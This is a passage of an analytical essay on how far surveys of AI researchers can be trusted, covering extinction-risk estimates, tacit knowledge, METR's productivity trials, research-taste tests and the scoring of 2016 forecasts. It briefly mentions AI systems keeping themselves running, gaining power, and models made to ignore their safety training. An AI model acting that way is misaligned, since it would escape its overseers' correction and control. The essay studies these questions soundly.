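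How concerned researchers appear about existential risk also depends on which other risks it is compared with. It ranked low in answers to an open question from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, and ESPAI respondents ranked their concerns in a similar order. Among eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, the spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when ranked by extreme concern. But every scenario, including those ranked lowest, was of at least substantial concern to more than 30% of respondents.

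Grace and colleagues cite two other surveys that also didn't collect probability estimates. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 17% were pessimistic. Similarly, 68% of ESPAI respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They couldn't have reported this if they had been able to choose only between optimism and pessimism.

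### Experts and superforecasters

XPT participants estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians for each group.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

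The AI experts' 3% is hard to compare with ESPAI's 5%, which includes disempowerment and covers a longer period, the next hundred years. XPT's sample was also small, with 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risk altogether, so the interval for the AI experts runs from 0.5% to 10%, which includes the ESPAI figure.

The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of the AI experts'. The intervals for these two groups overlap slightly, but all three expert groups gave higher medians than the 88 superforecasters, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Selection may explain part of it, because people who believe that humanity could soon die out are more likely to study the question for a living. The highest median also came from only 15 people. Superforecasters often start from how frequently something has happened before, and human extinction has never happened. This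 habit works well for ordinary political questions but may mislead them about a new technology. Each group's accuracy on nearer events is relevant to how much to trust it, but good short-range forecasts don't guarantee good ones about extinction.

Experts may also disagree because many of them don't know the arguments. In a 2025 survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

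People who find an AI catastrophe implausible have little reason to learn the vocabulary of AI risk, so their lack of concern may have come first, and reading more might not make them worry more. Familiarity with a term like "instrumental convergence" also partly reflects membership in the community that uses it. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' low estimates, since experts argued the case to them during a tournament.

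### The same question for a Harvard audience

In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* an adapted version of ESPAI's any-cause question. Nate Soares, a co-author of both the study and the book, gave the talk. He is also president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after.

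Before the talk, the median answer was already in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in ESPAI. The mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2%. Kestin and Soares point out that the surveys differed in their respondents, wording, answer format and date, any of which could have affected the results.

The new wording told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This changes the event. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance of disaster if nobody restrains the companies, a 2% chance if somebody does, and even odds of restraint:

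> chance without the assumption = (0.5 × 0.30) + (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.16

This person would answer 16% to the ESPAI question and 30% to the Harvard one without any change of view.

The answer format may also have raised the estimates. ESPAI respondents typed in a number, but the Harvard audience chose from seven ranges, the middle one being 40–60% ("roughly a coin flip"). People without a firm opinion may well pick the middle option. The lowest range was "under 5%", so someone who put the risk at one in a million had to choose the same range as someone who put it at 4%. Kestin and Soares counted both as 2.5% when calculating the mean.

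The audience was probably the most important difference, since people who spend an evening at a talk with that title are not typical. The form also included a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, with the same wording as two earlier polls. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The wording can't explain the gap, and although AI advanced a good deal between the polls, that probably isn't enough to explain a difference of more than 50 points at one university.

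The event lasted about an hour and included counterarguments from Kestin, who moderated the discussion. Afterwards, the median estimate rose to the 60–80% range and the mean to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept the same range. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

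Some of the audience may have learned something from the speaker, and others may have felt that a higher answer was expected of them. Either way, newcomers' estimates rose by 12 points on average in one evening, which suggests that their first answers had little basis. Many ESPAI respondents are also new to this question, although they know far more about AI than the audience did.

### Why nobody can score these forecasts

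Checking calibration requires many resolved forecasts, but human extinction can happen only once, and nobody could have observed an earlier case. Researchers also disagree about which past events to use to calculate a rate. Some compare AI to earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, while others compare it to the arrival of a more capable competitor, after which many species have died out.

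Two of the four ESPAI questions, on any cause and loss of control, have no time limit at all, so no amount of survival can settle them. The hundred-year question does have a deadline, but even its outcome would reveal little. Take one forecaster who gives extinction a 5% chance over some period and another who gives it 0.38%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.00001, both close to perfect. Suppose an observer had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right. After the period ends without a disaster, the observer should update as follows:

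> chance that the 5% forecaster was right = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9962) = 0.488

A century without extinction would lower the observer's confidence in the higher estimate from 50% to 49%. Extinction would be strong evidence for the higher estimate, but nobody would be left to use it. Forecasters also can't be rewarded for being right about extinction, so some researchers have looked for other ways to encourage careful answers.

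Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the survey, told Scientific American that almost any result from the questions that assume HLMI could be used to support alarm. He has a point, because the stakes are so large that even the superforecasters' 0.38% amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Whether the figure is 0.38% or 5% therefore matters less for policy than the dispute suggests, since either would justify serious precautions. An estimate of 1 in 15 million would not, so the "1 in X" experiment is more troubling for policymakers than the disagreement between experts and superforecasters.

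AI Impacts argues that governments have to rely on guesses anyway, because a decision to rush a technology or regulate it carefully depends on an implicit guess about the size of its benefits and harms. It adds that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated one. The FAQ recommends responding to the estimates with urgent, more dedicated analysis rather than acting on the exact figures. This is sensible because the estimates can differ by a factor of two between similar questions.

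Researchers can also score forecasts about steps on the way to a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices, and 61% of respondents gave this less than a 40% chance. They also asked which of eleven traits at least some leading systems will have by 2043. The only trait with a median answer below "even chance" was taking actions to gain power, which is central to a prominent argument that AI could cause extinction. Good forecasts on these questions would help to identify which researchers understand how the systems are developing, though they wouldn't prove that anyone's estimate of extinction is right.

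## What practitioners know but cannot state

ESPAI collects dates, probabilities, ratings and a few comments. A critic could say that this leaves out experts' most valuable asset, their tacit knowledge. Philosophers and sociologists have studied it mostly in laboratories and workshops, so applying their ideas to forecasts takes some care.

### Skills that resist description

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something. A person can know that a bicycle stays up when the rider steers into the fall and still be unable to ride one. Ryle argued against the view that people act skilfully by first consulting a rule and then applying it. People can apply a rule well or badly. If applying it well required a second rule, applying the second would require a third, and nobody would ever act. So at least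 some skill must work without stated rules.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a friend's face among thousands but can't say how. Polanyi thought that research depends on the same ability, because a scientist who picks a good problem must sense something about the answer before having it. If he was right, AI researchers may have a sense of where their field is going that they couldn't defend in an argument.

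In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied several British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser from Canada. None succeeded using written sources alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Some of what they learned was unknown even to their teachers. For example, one electrical lead had to be short, and builders who copied the layout of a working machine kept it short without realising that its length mattered.

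Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could state but don't, because they are keeping it secret, assume that everyone knows it or haven't noticed it themselves.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge lies in the body and brain. A cyclist balances without being able to explain how, and an explanation wouldn't help a beginner much.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge comes from living among people who share a practice. Cycling in city traffic requires a sense of what local drivers expect, which differs between cities.

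Machine learning probably involves all three. A team may rely on a setting that keeps training stable and never think to publish it. An experienced researcher may glance at a training curve and feel that something is wrong. People in the field also learn which kinds of published results their colleagues trust.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if their designers retired without training successors. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A better survey questionnaire might collect knowledge that experts have not yet put into words, but not knowledge that they cannot put into words.

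Part of their evidence is how long other countries took to copy the American design. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945. Soviet scientists still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the bomb. But they also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the delay doesn't reflect tacit knowledge alone. Britain took longer than the Americans too, although several British scientists had worked on the original. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, since those scientists should have brought some tacit knowledge home. Perhaps each of them knew only a small part of what a large organisation had learned.

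MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes how physicists underestimated the work of designing the atomic bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, told a colleague that the design would be easy once they had the plutonium. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff was about 3,000. The laboratory grew partly because it had taken on purifying plutonium, but mostly because practical tasks such as making a suitable gun, moulding explosives and timing detonators were much harder than anyone had expected.

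The same physicists correctly predicted that the bomb would be at least a thousand times as powerful as a chemical explosive. They understood nuclear physics but lacked the practical knowledge of engineers, and didn't realize it. A survey of physicists in 1942 would have recorded a good forecast of the bomb's power and a very bad one of the effort needed to build it. No change to the questionnaire would have fixed the second forecast, because the respondents didn't have this practical knowledge in any form.

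### A number without reasons

Applied to surveys of AI researchers, the argument from tacit knowledge has three steps:

1. Practitioners have skill that they cannot put into words.
2. A questionnaire records only what people put into words.
3. A questionnaire therefore misses part of what practitioners know.

The first step is well supported, but the second overlooks that people can state a judgement they can't explain. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. When researchers asked how they knew, the nurses at first couldn't say. But they could have correctly ticked "yes" on a form that asked only whether the baby was becoming ill. Likewise, a researcher who could give no reasons for a probability of HLMI by 2047 could still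 be expressing a tacit sense of the field.

Nuclear weapons designers regularly use their judgement to make numerical predictions. They use computer programs to predict how much energy a bomb will release, but they insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs did not replace human judgement. One designer called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy was within 25% of it. The designers could also compare each prediction with a test explosion and adjust their programs, but nobody can yet check a prediction about HLMI against the outcome.

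Simple answers can reveal a rule that the person never stated. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein review, 29 clinicians used 11 personality-test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each score and turned each clinician's weights into a formula. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the same weights every time while the clinicians were inconsistent.

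This method needs many judgements of similar cases. An ESPAI respondent answers a single question about the date of HLMI, which is far too little to reconstruct how they think. A survey could come closer by asking each researcher about dozens of near-term developments that vary in known ways, such as the amount of computing power they require. Analysts could then model the researcher's judgement and test the model against events.

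A reader can't tell from a bare number whether an answer of 20 years comes from long experience or a moment's guess. Asking respondents for their reasons would only partly help, because people can be mistaken about why they chose an answer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Although the pairs were identical, 40% of the shoppers chose the one furthest to the right and only 12% the one furthest to the left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Similarly, a researcher who cites trends in computing power to explain a date for HLMI may be sincere but have chosen the date for another reason, such as having seen it in the news.

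Experts' confidence is also a poor guide to whether their intuitions are correct. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people's confidence in an intuition depends largely on whether the information behind it forms a coherent story. That information can be flimsy, and correct intuitions don't feel different from mistaken ones. Giving more weight to the most confident respondents could therefore make a survey's forecast worse.

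### When intuition deserves trust

Even if numbers can carry tacit knowledge, researchers may have none about the date of HLMI. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions work well. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions that people must meet to develop trustworthy intuition:

- Their environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues to what will happen.
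- They must have enough chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

A fire commander meets both conditions, because a burning building usually shows signs before it collapses, and the commander soon finds out whether it does. Long-term political forecasters do not meet the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's fifteen-year study, in which experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the experts failed because the task is impossible.

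Machine-learning researchers make many kinds of judgement, and the conditions for reliable intuition apply differently to each. Someone who runs hundreds of small experiments a year learns within hours or days whether a change helped, so their intuition about the next one could be good. Feedback on a forecast of which research programme will succeed in three years comes much more slowly, and a researcher sees only a few such cases in a career. HLMI has never arrived, so nobody has had practice at predicting it. Most respondents to the 2023 survey were also too new to their area to have checked even one ten-year forecast.

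Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers some of a profession's tasks but not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. People have trouble seeing where their skill ends because they bring the same knowledge and confidence to both tasks. Physicists at Los Alamos missed this boundary when they went from predicting the power of the bomb to predicting how hard it would be to build. AI researchers do something similar when they go from today's experiments to predicting when machines will be able to do all human work.

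AI progress is arguably more regular than politics. Computing power and benchmark scores have followed fairly steady trends, which provide valid cues for forecasting. This is a good reason to think that AI forecasting isn't hopeless, but it gives little support to intuition, because anybody can read a trend off a graph. If the trends are what make forecasting possible, then the useful knowledge is explicit, and practitioners have an advantage only if they can tell when a trend is about to break. It is unclear whether they can, and few of them have had the chance to learn from several breaks.

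Questions about occupations pose a different problem, because they concern other people's tacit knowledge. To say when machines could replace surgeons, a researcher needs to know what surgeons do, including the parts that surgeons can't describe. The economist David Autor coined the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of automating tasks that people perform without knowing the rules. Machine learning has reduced this difficulty, since a system can learn from examples instead of written rules. But a researcher who knows surgery only from the outside may still forecast too early a date by overlooking skills that the examples don't contain, as the physicists overlooked the skills of gunsmiths and metallurgists.

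The argument from tacit knowledge is therefore strongest for the near future. Researchers may well sense which methods will work in the next year or two, but a survey that asks only about HLMI and a list of distant milestones doesn't capture this. They probably have little tacit knowledge about dates decades away for a questionnaire to miss.

### Four reasons why a survey lacks something

At least three kinds of gap in survey data have nothing to do with the limits of language, though people sometimes call them all "tacit knowledge." Each calls for a different response. The examples are hypothetical.

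| What is missing | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | A researcher senses that a method will stop improving but can't say why | Asking for a judgement instead of reasons, or watching the person work |
| Confidential information | A laboratory employee has seen an unreleased model | Anonymity or permission to speak |
| Something nobody asked about | A researcher expects a shortage of electricity to slow progress, and the form has no question on it | Better questions or room for comments |
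| Something nobody knows | Whether a method that no one has invented will be necessary | More research, or waiting |

Collins's definition of tacit knowledge is wider than the one in the table, since his relational kind includes secrets and things nobody thought to mention. The narrower definition is more useful for judging a survey, because anonymity helps people share secrets but not hunches they can't express.

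Tacit knowledge can also become explicit. The researchers who studied the neonatal nurses went through particular cases with them and identified the cues the nurses had been using. Kahneman and Klein report that some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and that a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses elsewhere confirmed the cues, and the researchers wrote a training programme. So a survey respondent who can't explain an answer may still have reasons that a longer interview could bring out.

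The last row of the table is the easiest to forget. Experts who leave a blank on the survey form may have no further knowledge about what will happen, so a blank doesn't necessarily mean they know more than they wrote.

### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

Researchers can check whether practitioners' stated judgements match measurements, though they cannot directly compare a person's unspoken knowledge with a survey answer. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years.

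The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, which took about two hours each on average. They predicted how long each task would take them with and without AI. The team then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. The developers timed their own work, and most recorded their screens. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. The team also asked outside experts to predict the result after reading a detailed description of the trial.

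| | Change in working time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% shorter |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed afterward that it had taken 80. The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and even the lower end contradicts every group's forecast.

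The developers knew fairly well which tasks would take long. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which they had never been able to see directly because they did each task only once. This fits Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Programmers get feedback on how long a task takes, but not on how long it would have taken with other tools.

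The developers' behaviour suggests that they did not know, even tacitly, that AI was slowing them down. They were free not to use AI when it was allowed, but they used it in about 84% of those cases in the recordings that the team examined. People who sensed that a tool was slowing them down would probably have used it less, unless they liked it for other reasons. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and a few felt that the experiment had encouraged them to overuse it.

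Becker and colleagues list tacit knowledge as one of five likely causes of the slowdown in their trial. Developers reported that AI lacked important unwritten knowledge about their projects, and they lost more time on tasks they knew well. The researchers warn that their evidence on causes is only suggestive. If tacit knowledge did contribute, the developers relied on it in their work and could mention it afterwards, but did not take it into account when they forecast how useful AI would be.

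This is a more serious problem for surveys than tacit knowledge is. Even a perfect questionnaire would have recorded the developers' mistaken belief that AI made them faster. The machine-learning experts, who resemble ESPAI's respondents more closely, were further from the truth than the developers. But the trial tested one judgement about the present, with 16 people and the tools of early 2025. It did not test whether researchers can predict AI progress, or whether the developers would have learned to judge AI's effect if they had seen their results every week.

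The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first group, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

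METR calls these data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably added to the problem. Like a survey with non-response bias, the trial tended to miss the people and tasks for which AI saved the most time, so METR thinks the true saving is likely larger.

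METR also thinks that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, partly because of conversations with participants. Such conversations call for caution, since developers in the first trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect. Turning down paid work rather than doing it without AI is stronger evidence that developers value the tools, but it can't show how much time the tools save, because people may also give up income to make their work less tiring.

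METR (May 2026) described surveys as "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, cheap to run and able to address questions that would otherwise be intractable. It said the most severe problem with surveys is that respondents struggle with complex quantitative questions. Respondents face such a question when asked for the date by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 50% likely to exist.

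### Predicting which idea will work

Choosing between research ideas is closer to what AI researchers are supposed to be good at than estimating how much time a tool saves, and their choices can be checked against results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave researchers short descriptions of two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and asked them which had done better in published experiments.

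The team recruited 25 experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and assigned five to each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on their topic, and the rest had read widely about it. The experts judged 45 pairs in all, spending an average of nine minutes on each and writing down a reason for each choice. The majority vote of the five experts was right on 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as chance.

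Taking the best expert on each topic raised accuracy to 60%, which Wen and colleagues treat as a ceiling for human performance. But they picked the best experts on the same pairs they used to score them, so luck inflates the figure. If five people each guess at random on nine pairs, the luckiest will get about 69% right on average, so the 60% is no evidence that any expert had skill.

The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce, so they shared little knowledge or error. On average, an expert's choice matched the majority of the five 75% of the time, but that majority includes the expert's own vote. Five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time.

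With only 45 pairs, the test can't rule out modest skill. The margin of error on the majority vote is about 15 percentage points either way. If each expert had a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority would be right 59% of the time, and 45 pairs could easily be too few to detect that. The pairs were also unusually hard, judging by how a language model did on them.

That model was a version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a paper search tool. It got 64.4% of the experts' pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Before training, it had done no better than chance. The team checked that it wasn't just choosing the newer or longer idea. It also got 63.6% right on a set of unpublished ideas.

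The model's success shows that the descriptions contain valid cues. Kahneman and Klein's first condition for skilled intuition therefore holds at least partly, and the task is possible in a way that forecasting distant political events may not be. The experts more likely lacked the second condition, enough feedback to learn the cues. The model had seen thousands of comparisons with their results, while a researcher runs a few projects a year and rarely learns how the rejected alternatives would have done. Kahneman and Klein note that statistical methods tend to beat people in such situations, where cues are weak and consistency matters.

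The model improved greatly when the team trained it on bare outcomes, but it stayed near chance, at 48%, when they trained it on written reasoning that had led to correct answers. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was bad, because the untrained model had been guessing and would often have reached the right answer by a worthless argument. One could also see a parallel with tacit knowledge, in that words may fail to convey the skill.

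People often chose the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one. They seem to have relied on how impressive an idea sounded rather than on knowledge gained from experience. Researchers could bring the same bias to a survey about future AI, expecting too much from sophisticated methods and too little from scaling up simple ones.

The test misses much of the experts' tacit knowledge. The experts read summaries of other people's work. They couldn't run a small experiment, look at the data or talk to the inventors, where a practitioner's feel for the work would be most useful. Having to give reasons may also have pushed them towards choices that were easy to defend. The pairs came from published papers, so the test barely measures whether experts can recognise the many ideas that fail before anyone writes them up.

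A much larger human test would now be easy to arrange. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards to train small language models. Testing researchers on 1,000 of these pairs would cut the margin of error from 15 points to about three, which is small enough to detect even slight skill.

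### Whether experts share a sense of good research

Researchers often call the ability to recognise a promising project "taste". It is a good candidate for tacit knowledge, since people learn it by working with others and find it hard to define. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far AI safety researchers agree in such judgements, as part of a test of whether AI models could judge research proposals.

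The team asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety to score 135 proposals written by an AI model. Each proposal responded to one of 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, the team checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair.

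Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If they share a sense of what makes a proposal good, it barely showed in their first answers.

| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All answers | 53% | 49% |

Agreement did not rise overall after discussion. It rose only among judgements that researchers then held with strong confidence, which made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. The final benchmark keeps only those judgements where the two scores also differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

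These higher figures describe only the cases that the team selected for being clear, so they do not measure agreement among safety researchers in general. They do show that the researchers shared some standards. Strong confidence was useful for finding these cases. This is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence, which concerns accuracy, because here confidence predicted only agreement. No one carried out the proposed projects to find out which were worth doing, and ten people from two closely connected research communities could easily share a mistake.

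In the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% to different weightings of importance, novelty and feasibility. These two kinds of disagreement are the most likely to reflect tacit knowledge. But in 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A good part of what looked like a difference in taste was therefore error or missing information, which a few minutes of conversation could correct. ESPAI's respondents answer alone, without a discussion that could correct such mistakes.

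The time limit may have contributed to this. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Ten minutes is still far more than ESPAI respondents can give to any one question.

Claude Fable 5, the best of the AI models the team tested, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. The details suggest simpler causes than a lack of taste in the written record on which models learn. Many models changed their answers when the two proposals swapped places, and they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question. Removing that question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the pairs it affected, though there were only 18. Wen and colleagues' model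 also began at chance and then learned the task from examples, which is another reason to be cautious about blaming the written record.

A test of tacit knowledge should ideally let people use it. *TasteVal* (2026) comes closer by scoring what researchers achieve instead of what they say. Its 24 participants had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first spent 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant literature. At least two people then attempted each task with the same time, computing power and AI programming assistant. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, so differences in their scores should mostly reflect their choice of experiments.

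Researchers with good taste can show it in such a test without explaining anything. If participants also wrote down forecasts of their results before starting, the test could show whether the people who run the best experiments are also the best forecasters. If they are, their answers to a questionnaire could reflect their tacit knowledge. But if research skill and forecasting accuracy were unrelated, a researcher's skill would be a poor reason to trust their dates, even for the next few months.

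## Researcher surveys compared with what happened

AI Impacts has asked ESPAI respondents when machines will be able to do dozens of tasks much narrower than HLMI, from folding laundry to writing a history essay. Machines can now do many of these tasks, so the accuracy of those forecasts can be checked.

### Turning a date into a score

To score a survey's forecasts, an analyst picks a date and works out the probability respondents gave that machines could do each task by then. The analyst then judges whether machines could do each task by that date, and averages the squared errors over all tasks to get the survey's Brier score.

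For example, the median answers in 2016 gave AI a 10% chance of transcribing noisy, accented speech as well as a typical person within 5 years, and a 50% chance within 10. The implied chance within five and a half years was therefore a little over 10%. Rounded to 10%, this forecast adds (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 to the total if machines could do the task by then, and 0.10² = 0.01 if they couldn't.

It is hard to judge whether these forecasts came true, because ESPAI asks when a task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't, since laboratories may not have tried the task or may have kept a success quiet. For example, one of the tasks is beating people at the mobile game Angry Birds, and few laboratories have much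 to gain from doing that.

### The 2016 forecasts, checked in 2023

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, scored forecasts for 32 tasks from the first round. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers because the shortest horizon in the fixed-years form was ten years. He checked the tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" allows a laboratory a year to do the work, he scored respondents' forecasts for the first five and a half years.

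Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the question, or up to 10% if it was lower than that. He ruled that machines had done 10 of the 32 tasks. His rulings and the published median dates are enough to rebuild the score:

| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Done | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | (6 × 0.81) + (18 × 0.01) = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
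| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. About 70% of the total comes from the six tasks that machines had done but respondents had thought unlikely. These were transcribing speech, filming a scene from a new angle, writing simple Python code, explaining moves in a computer game, and answering two kinds of open question.

Levermore originally reported a score of 0.19 and later revised it to 0.21. Levermore doesn't explain the change in either version, but judging one task differently would be enough to produce it. Moving a task with a 10% forecast from "not done" to "done" adds 0.80 to the total, or 0.025 to the average.

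At least one ruling is open to dispute. Levermore ruled that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks and pass plagiarism detectors, but another analyst ruled a few months later that it could. Counting the essay as done would raise the score to 0.24. Levermore was 90% confident that the true number of completed tasks was between 7 and 15. If all the doubtful cases were tasks with a 10% forecast, the score could be as good as 0.14 or as bad as 0.34.

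The respondents were good at predicting how many tasks machines would do, but their views about *which* tasks barely improved their score. By Levermore's estimate, they expected machines to do about nine of the 32 tasks, or 29%. Giving every task a 29% chance would have scored 0.215, compared with 0.213 for the respondents. Levermore concludes that the experts did fairly well, because always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, but that standard is easy to beat when fewer than a third of the tasks were done.

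Levermore also made rough estimates of the unrounded probabilities, such as 15% for a task with a 10% chance in 5 years and a 50% chance in 10. Matching these estimates to the tasks as closely as possible again gives about 0.21, so the rounding doesn't explain the result.

Levermore found some evidence that respondents knew which areas would advance fastest. When he shuffled the forecasts randomly among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. However, he reports only one shuffle, and it scored worse than average. With the rounded forecasts, the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts. The respondents may have had some sense of the order, but 32 tasks are too few to show it clearly.

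He also tested how the score would have changed if everyone had expected slower or faster progress. It would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both) if all the dates had been 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 if the distances had been divided by 1.5. This suggests that the pace people expected was about right overall, though the test is sensitive to their preference for round numbers. Thirteen tasks had a 10% date exactly five years away, just inside the cutoff of five and a half years, so a small delay would move all of them past it.

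The fixed-years answers from 2016, in which respondents supplied probabilities, reached their first deadline in the summer of 2026, so researchers can now score them too. The result could be quite different from the one for respondents who supplied years. That group gave AI a 50% chance of composing a Top 40 song within ten years, while those who supplied probabilities gave it 27.5%.

### The same tasks in 2022

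In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 article for the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 results with the years in which AI first did each task. He was impressed by the 2016 respondents. By his count, they dated six tasks too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90% confidence range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players by 2022, and it had not.

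The 2022 respondents did much worse. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had done earlier than they expected, and they had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of being done so soon. They also predicted the order of the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted order and the actual one.

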